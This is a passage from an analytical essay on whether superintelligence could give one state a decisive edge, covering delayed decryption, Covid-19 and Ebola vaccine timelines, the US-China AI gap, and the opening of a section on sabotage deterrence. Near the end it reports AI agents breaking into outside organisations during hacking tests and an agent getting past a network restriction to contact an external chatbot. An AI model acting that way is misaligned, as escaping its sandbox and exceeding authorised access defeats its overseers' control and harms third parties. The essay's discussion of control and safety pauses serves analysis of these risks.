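New encryption protects only new messages. Suppose a spy agency records an encrypted exchange between two embassies in 2026. The recording includes both the public-key messages that set up the AES key and the AES-encrypted text. The embassies switch to post-quantum encryption in 2029. If the agency learns to break the old public-key method in 2031, it can still recover the AES key from its recording and read the text. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

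This gives codebreaking an advantage that no weapon in the earlier cases has. Even with a lead of only a month, a first mover could decrypt an archive built up over decades, and its rivals could not reverse this. The archive's value is less certain. A submarine's position is useless within days, as Bletchley found, but its design, the sound of its propeller or the name of a spy can stay valuable for 20 years.

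Messages that never depended on public-key encryption would stay safe. If a courier carried a 256-bit AES key to an embassy by hand, recordings of the embassy's encrypted messages contain nothing that would reveal the key. Digital signatures are also less exposed to delayed attack, because a forged signature is useful only while other people's computers still accept the old signature scheme.

### What a break would be worth

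A first mover could use a practical break in encryption almost at once. It could test the break directly, because a wrong key produces gibberish, whereas its leaders would have to rely on a simulation before a disarming strike. Duncan Jones, of the quantum computing company Quantinuum, told ITPro that the first states to break encryption will quietly read secrets and steal intellectual property rather than announce it.

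A state with very good hacking tools can already get some of that intelligence by stealing messages from a phone or computer before encryption or after decryption. Breaking the encryption would let it read vast amounts of the traffic passing through undersea cables and satellites, without leaving a trace on the target's machines. That might reveal a rival's plans, negotiating positions and military procedures, and perhaps its submarines' patrol schedules if anyone had sent them over a vulnerable channel.

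Forged signatures could do more direct harm. Computers install updates automatically when the maker's signature looks genuine, so an attacker who could forge it might make them install malicious software. This has happened on a small scale with Flame, a spying program that researchers discovered in the Middle East in 2012, which carried a forged Microsoft signature. Its makers exploited a weakness in MD5, an old fingerprinting method, using a variant of a known attack that academics had not seen before. Xiaoyun Wang had helped to break MD5 publicly eight years earlier, but Microsoft still used it in one part of its system.

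Financial disruption might not require breaking encryption. The Straits Times' *Bitcoin hits two-year low as AI, quantum concerns rattle crypto* reports that Bitcoin fell by as much as 14 percent, to below $50,800, on 3 December 2026, the day after the NSA's warning, although nobody had broken any encryption. Bitcoin is unusually exposed because anyone who could forge its signatures could spend other people's coins, and no authority could reverse the payment. Banks can freeze accounts and undo fraudulent transfers, but they could not do so for long if customers lost faith in every online payment. The first mover would have good reason to keep its method from leaking, because its own banks use much the same encryption.

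A rival government that suspected its encryption had been broken could protect its most important messages fairly quickly. It could send AES keys by courier to embassies, bases and command posts, or one-time pads if it no longer trusted AES. Pads were once too bulky for heavy use, but a 20-terabyte drive now holds enough random data to encrypt a continuous video call for a year. A shortcut specific to AES would probably not break SM4, China's own symmetric cipher, but a general method for breaking elliptic curves would also work against Chinese public-key encryption.

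These measures would do little for companies or ordinary citizens, because couriers cannot deliver a pad to every bank customer. They also work only if the government acts on its suspicion and distributes the keys before a crisis makes couriers too slow. A nuclear state that had distributed its keys in time would lose many of its secrets, and perhaps much of its commerce, but it could still send the order to retaliate.

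## Covid-19 vaccines and defence against engineered pandemics

Even a state that could still launch its missiles might be threatened with disease. Biodefence means detecting, blocking and treating outbreaks, whether deliberate or accidental. If superintelligence made one country's biodefence good enough, that country might threaten others with an epidemic it did not fear itself. Covid-19 is the best guide to how long such protection takes, because rich governments spent heavily to speed up every step.

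### Where the time went

On 11 January 2020 a colleague of the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen published the genome of the new coronavirus online. Two days later the American company Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of their vaccine. It used messenger RNA (mRNA), which the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it.

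| Step | Date | Days after the genome's release |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna's design settled | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| First volunteer injected | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| Start of the large trial | 27 July 2020 | 198 |
| First result on whether it worked | 16 November 2020 | 310 |
| US authorisation | 18 December 2020 | 342 |
| Half of Americans fully vaccinated, with any vaccine | early August 2021 | about 570 |

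The Covid-19 vaccine took only two days to design because of years of earlier work. Scientists studying related coronaviruses had already learned which part of the virus to copy and how to keep it in the right shape, and others had spent decades turning mRNA into a usable medicine. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would therefore have got it to Americans only two days sooner. Superintelligence might do far more against a virus like HIV, which nobody understands as well and which still has no vaccine more than 40 years after its discovery.

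Trials took most of the first year. Moderna gave 30,000 volunteers two injections of either the vaccine or a placebo, four weeks apart, and began counting infections two weeks after the second. The first analysis rested on 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group, so the vaccine was about 94 percent effective. More computing could not have made those cases appear sooner, because their timing depended on how fast the virus was spreading around the volunteers.

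A government can approve a vaccine before a large trial is finished if it accepts more risk. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after testing it on only 76 people, and a later trial found that it worked. But in 1976 the United States vaccinated some 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. At that rate, vaccinating all 340 million Americans today would cause about 3,400 cases. A leader facing a deadly epidemic would probably accept that, but without a large trial nobody would know the rate beforehand.

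Even after authorisation, it took nearly eight months to vaccinate half of all Americans. In low-income countries, fewer than one person in ten had received at least one dose by the end of 2021.

### A hundred days

The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Modellers estimate that delivering Covid-19 vaccines on that schedule would have saved more than 8 million lives, according to allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future*. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026) found the target "not yet achievable in many areas".

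An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which the government declared on 15 May 2026, soon tested the mission. Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the Zaire virus behind most Ebola outbreaks, caused it, and no country had approved a vaccine against Bundibugyo. By 29 November, Congo had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

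The early steps were fast. Lurie and Kelland (2026) report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that the Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of the active ingredient for the first trials of a vaccine from Oxford University. Researchers gave the first volunteers experimental vaccines 80 days after Congo reported its first case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic of 2014–16. Lurie and Kelland both work for CEPI, the international partnership that funded much of this work, so they have an interest in praising its speed, but they concede that the speed did not change the course of the epidemic.

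No vaccine had been approved by day 100. On 30 November, 199 days after the declaration, the Oxford vaccine entered a trial to test whether it prevents disease, and the Serum Institute had by then made about 620,000 doses, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) expects results in early 2027.

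The delay occurred even though candidate designs existed. In June the research organisation IAVI (2026) announced that it would develop the candidate that WHO's experts ranked first. That vaccine had already protected monkeys, but nobody had tested it in people. The experts thought an efficacy trial could begin only after another seven to nine months, according to Africa Global Village's *Experts convened by WHO advise on candidate treatments and vaccines*.

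The trial also depends on finding the contacts of each confirmed patient so that health workers can offer them the vaccine. But new cases keep appearing among people nobody was monitoring, and armed groups have attacked health workers in the region, according to WFTV's *A new vaccine being tested in Congo aims to halt the spread* (2026).

AI could plausibly speed up vaccine design, production planning, the choice of trial sites and the analysis of results. It might also learn to predict from blood tests whether a vaccine will protect people, which would remove the longest wait. Regulators already approve each year's new flu vaccines without a fresh efficacy trial. For an unfamiliar disease, though, someone must first collect data on which immune responses protect people. The body also takes a week or more to respond to an injection, and a factory built for thousands of doses cannot suddenly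 make billions.

### From a thousand infections to a million

Suppose health officials discover an outbreak when 1,000 people are infected, and the number doubles every 3 days. After 30 days it has doubled ten times, to just over a million. Another 30 days at that rate would bring it to a billion, although growth would slow as people stayed at home or became immune. A vaccine that arrived on day 100 would come too late for most of the world.

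Detecting the outbreak at 10 infections instead of 1,000 would gain about 20 days. Slowing its spread so that infections doubled every 10 days would gain more. They would reach a million on day 100, when a vaccine that met the 100-day target would become available, instead of on day 30.

Ebola spreads much more slowly than this, because people catch it mainly through contact with body fluids. Congo had 2,124 confirmed cases by 17 July, according to Technology Networks' *Existing Vaccine May Help Counter Ebola Outbreak* (2026), and over 7,200 by 13 September, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). The total took about 33 days to double over the summer and roughly 100 days in the autumn. Even an epidemic growing at less than a tenth of the speed in the example outpaced its vaccine.

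### Defences that need not wait for a vaccine

Most tests for disease look for a particular microbe. Metagenomic surveillance instead sequences all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or nasal swabs, so it can reveal a virus that nobody was looking for. But very little of the material comes from any one virus. Suppose that one fragment in 10 million comes from a new virus when 1 percent of a city is infected. When only one person in 10,000 is infected, the share would fall to one in a billion, and a laboratory that sequenced a billion fragments would expect to find just one from the virus.

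Cheaper sequencing would help detect an engineered pathogen early, as would AI that could recognise a dangerous sequence it had never seen. The closest thing to a real test is an American programme that samples arriving air travellers. In late 2021 it found one Omicron subvariant about six weeks before any other American laboratory reported it. But the virus was already known, and existing programmes cover only some airports and cities.

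Respirators are already available. An N95 mask filters out at least 95 percent of fine test particles, and American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted one reduces the particles a wearer inhales by 90 percent. Reusable rubber respirators filter at least as well and last for months, which makes them easier to stockpile. Results are weaker when people have to wear masks all day. In a trial of 1,009 health workers in four countries, published in 2022, those told to wear N95s caught Covid-19 about as often as those given surgical masks. Many may have caught the virus at home, and the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from N95s.

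Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, kills airborne microbes but hardly penetrates beyond the dead outer layer of skin, so people can use the lamps in occupied rooms. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber in Britain, the lamps cut airborne bacteria by 98 percent while a machine kept releasing more. There is much less evidence that they prevent illness in ordinary buildings. They also produce some ozone, and few buildings have them.

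These barriers work against any airborne microbe, and their effects multiply. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others on average, and lamps and respirators each prevented half of those infections, the average would fall to 3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, and the outbreak would shrink without a vaccine. With only one measure, the average would be 1.5 and the outbreak would keep growing.

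Broad-spectrum drugs, which act against many related viruses, are much less ready. Remdesivir, an antiviral that predates Covid-19, shortened the median recovery time of hospital patients with the disease from 15 days to 10, but did worse than antibody treatments against Zaire Ebola. Doctors in Congo are now testing it against Bundibugyo Ebola, and are testing a related pill, obeldesivir, in people who have just been exposed to the virus. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports that research funding for pandemic treatments fell by 63 percent in one financial year and 39 percent in the next, a total fall of more than three-quarters. Several American antiviral research centres have closed.

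A stockpile can protect people immediately if it contains the right product. The United States has enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, but in 2020 its national stockpile held only about 1 percent of the 3.5 billion respirators that officials thought a severe pandemic could require. It can also be unclear whether a vaccine stockpiled for one virus will protect people against a similar one. Ervebo is licensed against Zaire Ebola. In laboratory tests, antibodies from people who had received it blocked Bundibugyo virus from entering cells, Technology Networks reports, but the trial of whether it protects people against that virus began only in October. Someone engineering a disease would have good reason to choose one that existing stockpiles did not cover.

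### What AI has achieved in biology

AI can already design proteins that work in a test tube. In 2025 a Stanford-led team described language-model agents that designed 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against the Covid-19 virus. Two bound better to recent variants. Chai Discovery reported the same year that its model had found working antibodies for half of 52 targets, with no more than 20 designs tested for each. Older methods often screen thousands of candidates or more. But an antibody that binds to a virus in a laboratory may fail to protect a patient, or may be unsafe.

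In June 2022, South Korea approved SKYCovione, a Covid-19 vaccine built on a computer-designed particle. Scientists at the University of Washington had designed the particle with software that relied mainly on physics and predated today's AI models. The approval came 29 months after the release of the virus's genome, when most South Koreans had already received another vaccine.

AI might also help people who want to cause an epidemic. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together represented skills used in virology. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off.

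Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, though the AI group got further through most of the steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial does not rule out a doubling. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AI seems to help more with planning than with laboratory work. System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, often include tests of biological risk. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), people who used the model to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give novices dangerous help, and released it with stricter safeguards. OpenAI also added safeguards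 to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help.

All these tests used models from 2025, and later ones are far more capable. The tests also measured how much the models helped amateurs or people working alone, whereas a state already employs trained biologists. They are therefore poor evidence of what a government could do with superintelligence, in attack or defence.

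### Could a protected state threaten others?

A contagious disease is normally a bad weapon because it spreads back to the country that released it. The strategic claim is that a first mover that could protect its own people could threaten a rival with an epidemic, or secretly start one and let the rival's economy and army collapse. The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed after more than six years, which suggests that the victim might never prove who was responsible.

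The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, involving tens of thousands of people. It signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its work, much of it through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

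The Soviet case is good evidence that a state can hide a biological weapons programme for well over a decade, but it also suggests limits to what such a programme can achieve. The Soviet Union could not use these weapons for coercion while it denied having them, and it did not protect its own people from them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, most of whom lived or worked downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the truth only in 1992.

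A first mover would have to immunise a whole population secretly, which the Soviet Union did not do. It might hide the extra protection in the annual flu vaccine, but only about half of Americans get one, which would leave around 170 million people exposed. If the disease infected half of them and killed 1 percent of those infected, 850,000 Americans would die. Openly asking people to accept a vaccine for a disease nobody has seen would raise suspicion and might not work. In 2003 the US government hoped to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers against smallpox, but fewer than 40,000 agreed.

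Vaccination also leaves evidence. A rival could analyse a vial of the vaccine, or find unexplained antibodies in the blood of travellers. American donors supply most of the plasma the world uses to make medicines, so their antibodies regularly reach laboratories abroad. Even a rival that noticed nothing until an epidemic began could then ask why one country's people were already immune. A first mover could reduce this risk by protecting only its leaders and soldiers, if it was willing to sacrifice many of its other citizens.

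Mutation could also make an attacker's vaccine less effective. The Omicron variant appeared in November 2021, less than a year after the first authorisations, and spread easily among vaccinated people, although the vaccines still prevented many deaths. A disease released among a billion people would have many chances to mutate, and some variants might escape the attacker's vaccine. A state with superintelligence could update its vaccine faster than companies did in 2021, but it would still have to make and deliver the new doses while the disease was spreading back towards its own population. Lamps and respirators would be more dependable, since mutations do not help a virus pass through a filter.

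The disease would spread to allies too. The United States could hardly protect Japan, South Korea and all of Europe beforehand without telling many foreign officials, any of whom might reveal the secret. If it left these allies unprotected, it might kill millions of their citizens and lose the alliances that give it much of its power.

Disease is too slow to disarm a nuclear state. People take days or weeks to fall ill, while a missile crew needs only minutes to fire. A submarine crew that left port before the outbreak might remain healthy for months. If the victim's leaders believed a rival had caused the epidemic, they could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues do not include biodefence in their list of possible superweapons.

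### Who gains from a better vaccine?

The opposite view is that good biodefence benefits everyone, including the first mover's rivals. An infection that keeps spreading abroad can return in a new form, so even a selfish government has reason to help other countries stop it. Much biodefence work is already international. British scientists designed the Oxford vaccine for Bundibugyo, and an Indian company makes it. According to CEPI, the funders of the vaccine's trial in Congo include the European Commission, the United States, South Korea and Italy.

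A country with the only good vaccine could still decide who received it first. In March 2021 India, a major supplier to poorer countries, restricted exports of Covid-19 vaccines because its own cases were rising, and many of those countries waited months longer for doses. A first mover could demand political favours in return for early supplies, which might work on a poor country with no alternative.

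China's experience shows that having a better vaccine might achieve little against a major power. Chinese companies had vaccines by the end of 2020, but these were less effective than the Western mRNA vaccines. The main one was about 51 percent effective against symptomatic illness in a Brazilian trial, compared with about 95 percent for the mRNA vaccines in their own trials. China never approved the foreign mRNA vaccines for general use. It relied on lockdowns and border controls until December 2022, at great economic cost, and made no strategic concessions to obtain better vaccines. A deadlier disease would have put more pressure on its leaders, but would also have given them more reason to copy the foreign vaccines or steal their designs.

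### Attack against defence

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that biology favours the attacker, because a defender needs time to develop a treatment while the disease multiplies by itself, and many viruses still have no cure. The Covid-19 timeline supports this argument for vaccines and drugs. Hendrycks and colleagues say less about barriers that a country could install beforehand. A population would be a much harder target for any microbe if everyone had a good respirator and public buildings had clean air. These barriers don't need superintelligence, but like a missile shield, they take years to manufacture and install.

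Mirror life would be the hardest case to defend against. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each major kind. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such an organism, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. They thought nobody could create one for at least a decade, though superintelligence might shorten that time. They called for research towards creating one to stop.

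Mirror bacteria would be a terrible way for a first mover to gain dominance, because releasing them would destroy its own food supply as well as its rival's. Some existing antibiotics might protect people, but no state could treat all its forests, farmland and wild animals.

A desperate government that had lost its nuclear deterrent could threaten to release a disease if anyone tried to conquer it. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects AGI to put biological weapons within reach of small groups, and a state would be far better equipped than they are. The threat would need no missiles or submarines, and sensors designed to find those would not find a few vials in a freezer. Biodefence could therefore help a first mover in much the same way as missile defence, by blocking retaliation with weapons that a disarming strike had missed. The defence would have to be ready before the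 strike, and whether the first mover had time to build it would depend on how closely its rival was following.

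## The gap between American and Chinese AI, and how long a lead lasts

In 2026 the best Chinese AI models were roughly half a year behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023 American companies have built every model at the top of the index, and Chinese models have reached the same level 7 months later on average. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

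### What the measurements compare

Most other measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which are available only through the developer's own service. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but this is only a rough comparison of the two countries because Chinese companies such as Alibaba keep some of their models closed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models on hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer result from October.

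| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.3 against closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The four-month figure uses a lenient standard for when an open-weight model has matched a closed one. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as matching an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the gap rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index,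 compared with 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as the best closed models released four months before it, but on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. However, AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from February 2026 and earlier, so the result does not show how soon China would match the sudden improvement in April with Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

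Converting a gap in test scores into a lead in time requires knowing how fast scores are rising. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent. If the best score were rising by 6 percent a year, that would be a lead of half a year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, instead expects the gap to widen, with Chinese models falling up to nine months behind.

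Public tests probably understate the American lead. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice what public tests show, though testers may have lowered the Chinese models' scores by running them through outside services. American companies also keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the seven-month estimate.

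These figures do not cover secret military systems. A government could train a company's model on classified data and remove its safeguards, which would make it more useful to an army than any public model. A government could also take a year to approve a model for military use, and so lose its companies' lead. The gap between the two armed forces might therefore be much larger or smaller than seven months, and neither government can be sure which.

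A rival does not need the best model to do damage. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox patches into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before the patches reached users.

### How a follower keeps up

American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that this alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks Chinese companies make up about half of that through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. That would leave a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the measured gap, although there is little direct evidence of how much distillation helps.

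Distillation is widespread. ChinaTalk describes one campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges and focused on software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 percent. But resellers still offer Claude to Chinese customers through overseas accounts. Claude also has to show programmers the code it writes and the commands it runs, and a Chinese company can train on those without the reasoning.

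Distillation works only on a model that outsiders can use. If a government kept its superintelligence secret, its rivals would have no answers to copy, and its lead might be closer to 13 months than to 7. But the government would give up the money and the help with research that a public release could bring.

ChinaTalk compares the follower to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. Chinese researchers read American papers and learn which ideas work without repeating the failed experiments. They can also wait a few months and pay much less for the specialised training data that American laboratories commissioned. Ideas also flow from China to America, since DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have published methods for using chips more efficiently.

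Experienced staff know things that aren't in any published paper, but so far this has helped the United States more than China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research on 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. However, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more and more of the top researchers who studied in China are staying there.

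Stealing the model itself would be far quicker than any of these methods. If the file containing its trained parameters held two terabytes, a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in under five hours. The stolen model would be ready to run, unlike the secrets that atomic spies gave the Soviet Union, which still had to get its own plutonium. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts therefore expect espionage to make any advantage in AI short-lived.

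### Chips and export controls

A country that stole the model would still need chips to run it. With one-sixteenth of the United States' computing power, China could run only one copy for every 16 American ones. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that this might keep China uncompetitive even if both countries had the same model. The disadvantage would matter most in work that needs millions of copies, such as designing an entire arsenal, and less if a few thousand copies were enough to find flaws in the leader's weapons.

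Chinese models may also need less computing for each task. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. Prices also depend on profit margins and electricity costs, so they are only a rough guide to how much computing each model used.

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic calls these controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese companies have stayed close only through talent, loopholes and distillation. Anthropic competes with those companies and wants tighter controls, but it did spend more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

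China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips. Qian argues that the extra electricity cannot make up for the shortage of advanced chips and memory. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was improving quickly but still faced major bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses the company's own Ascend chips.

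Export controls act slowly. A rival keeps the chips it already has, and the controls give it a strong reason to build its own chip industry. They could preserve an American lead for several years, but are unlikely to widen it much in the first few months after superintelligence arrives.

### Four months at ten times the speed

Much of what the first mover could do with its lead depends on whether AI speeds up construction as well as research. Suppose it gets superintelligence four months before its rival and starts building a missile shield on the first day. If its research then runs at ten times the normal speed, it makes 40 months of ordinary progress before the rival catches up. But if construction still takes 36 months, the rival has equal AI for the last 32 of them. If construction also runs ten times as fast, the shield is finished in 3.6 months, before the rival has superintelligence.

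"Equal" here means as good as the first mover's AI was on the first day. The first mover's AI would have improved since then, so it would still be ahead. But the rival would have AI good enough to design such a shield, and almost three years to look for ways around it.

The calculation assumes that research immediately speeds up tenfold and that the lead stays at four months. It also assumes that the first mover needs no time to design or test the shield, and that the rival does nothing until it has its own superintelligence. In practice, the rival could start making dummy rockets or anti-satellite weapons as soon as it noticed the shield being built.

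The fast version also requires almost every part of the work to run ten times as fast, but concrete takes time to set and test flights cannot be hurried much. The table shows how much of a 36-month project could stay at ordinary speed, with the rest running ten times as fast, and still be finished within the first mover's lead.

| Lead | Share of the project that can stay at ordinary speed | Time at ordinary speed |
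|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1% | 13 days |
| 7 months | 10% | just under 4 months |
| 13 months | 29% | about 10 months |

With a four-month lead, a two-week delay at one factory could mean missing the deadline. A 13-month lead would leave some room for slow steps, so it matters whether a rival can shorten it by distilling or stealing the model. Cyberattack and codebreaking are largely unaffected by such delays.

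### Factories, armies and robots

Fearon's argument that factories and military reorganisation take time matters most when the deadline is this short. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, he adds that the people who must agree on each change have private information as well as conflicting aims. For example, an officer who commands tanks has little reason to admit that drones could replace tanks. Rendall and colleagues report that other sceptics point to delays in procurement and production.

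Fearon supports his argument with a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. No superintelligence could get around that proof. But one of the conditions is that no single person dictates the result, and armies routinely drop it by letting a commander decide. Hidden information is a more serious obstacle, because a commander who gets misleading reports can quickly give the wrong order.

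If robots built and staffed the factories, as Aschenbrenner suggests, the first mover could bypass these people. Robots do not belong to rival branches of the army, and an AI that ran both the factories and the weapons would not have to persuade anyone to adopt them. This would remove much of the delay that Fearon describes, but only once the robots had been built. A country with 1,000 sufficiently capable robots that needs a million has to double their number ten times. That would take five years if each doubling took six months, and ten months if each took one month, which is still longer than the present gap between American and Chinese AI.

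A government would also have to hand over its factories and weapons to machines within weeks of getting the machines. A cautious government would want to test the machines first, and officials and soldiers would carry out many of those tests.

### Would the lead grow by itself?

An intelligence explosion could make a short lead much more valuable. Delaney describes how a small initial advantage might grow quickly once one side automated AI research. He adds that supremacy would depend on the difference in capability, not on crossing some finishing line a week early.

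Faster progress lengthens a lead only if the follower speeds up less than the leader. Suppose the leader's research becomes ten times as fast, and a rival four months behind gets the same speedup when it reaches the same point. The rival stays four months behind, although each of those months now contains ten times as much progress. If the rival has fewer chips and becomes only five times as fast, the lead grows. The leader covers 40 months of ordinary progress in four months, while the rival starts four months later and takes eight, so it finishes eight months behind.

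Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic also said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. Even so, it found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress.

If AI did 26 percent of the research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would run only about 35 percent faster. AI would have to do 90 percent of the work instantly to make research ten times as fast, and 95 percent to make it twenty times as fast. An explosion could therefore begin with little warning, since automating the last few tasks would speed up research much more than automating the first quarter. But those last tasks might be the hardest to automate, and some experiments would still have to wait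 for chips.

Epoch's index shows a similar pattern. The best American score rose by about 10 points a year between March 2023 and August 2025, and by about 13 points a year from then until April 2026. The scores are too uncertain for the difference to mean much.

Any intelligence explosion would probably begin with software, because most AI research consists of writing and testing code. According to ChinaTalk, programming is also where Chinese models are closest to American ones. The general seven-month gap may therefore overstate how far ahead the United States would be when an explosion started.

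### Pausing to keep control

A superintelligence that did not follow its government's orders would give that government no advantage. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race encourages both sides to neglect safety, and that people could lose control of the future altogether. Delaney points out that losing control would be no better for China than American dominance. The first state to build a superintelligence therefore has to use some of its lead to check that it controls the system.

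Events in 2026 showed how this can happen with much weaker systems. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and the company halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

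In September an OpenAI agent got past a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. By December AISI had tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the interruption evidently did not stop OpenAI's progress for long.

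At today's speed, a two-week pause would use up about one-fifteenth of a seven-month lead. If research were running ten times as fast, the same pause would forgo almost five months of progress at today's speed. The leader would also have more to check, because its models would be changing faster than people could study them.

A company gives up less by holding back a finished model than by stopping training. It can keep improving its models in private, while its rivals have nothing new to learn from. ChinaTalk argues that if distillation and similar methods gain China six months, holding American models back for an extra six months might leave the balance between the two countries roughly unchanged. Holding a model back would not help against a rival that had stolen it.

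Using less computing power could also shorten the American lead by less than one might expect. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power produces a 13-month lead, and each of the four doublings contributes equally, each adds a little over three months. Halving American computing power would then shorten the lead by about three months. This estimate leaves out distillation and assumes that the past relationship between computing power and progress would continue.

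Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the fear of losing to China influences them more than the measured gap does, and that a larger lead might therefore never persuade them to slow down.

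The need for speed gives that fear some basis. Suppose a first mover with a seven-month lead spends three months making sure that it controls its superintelligence. That leaves four months to build its shield, and the amount of work that can stay at ordinary speed falls from almost four months to 13 days. If it skips the checks, it keeps those three months but has to trust its factories and weapons to a system it does not understand. Its rival might try to gain time by sabotaging the project without waiting to see which it chose.

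## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: the threat of sabotage by rivals

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state would act before its rival finished building a superintelligence rather than wait to retaliate.

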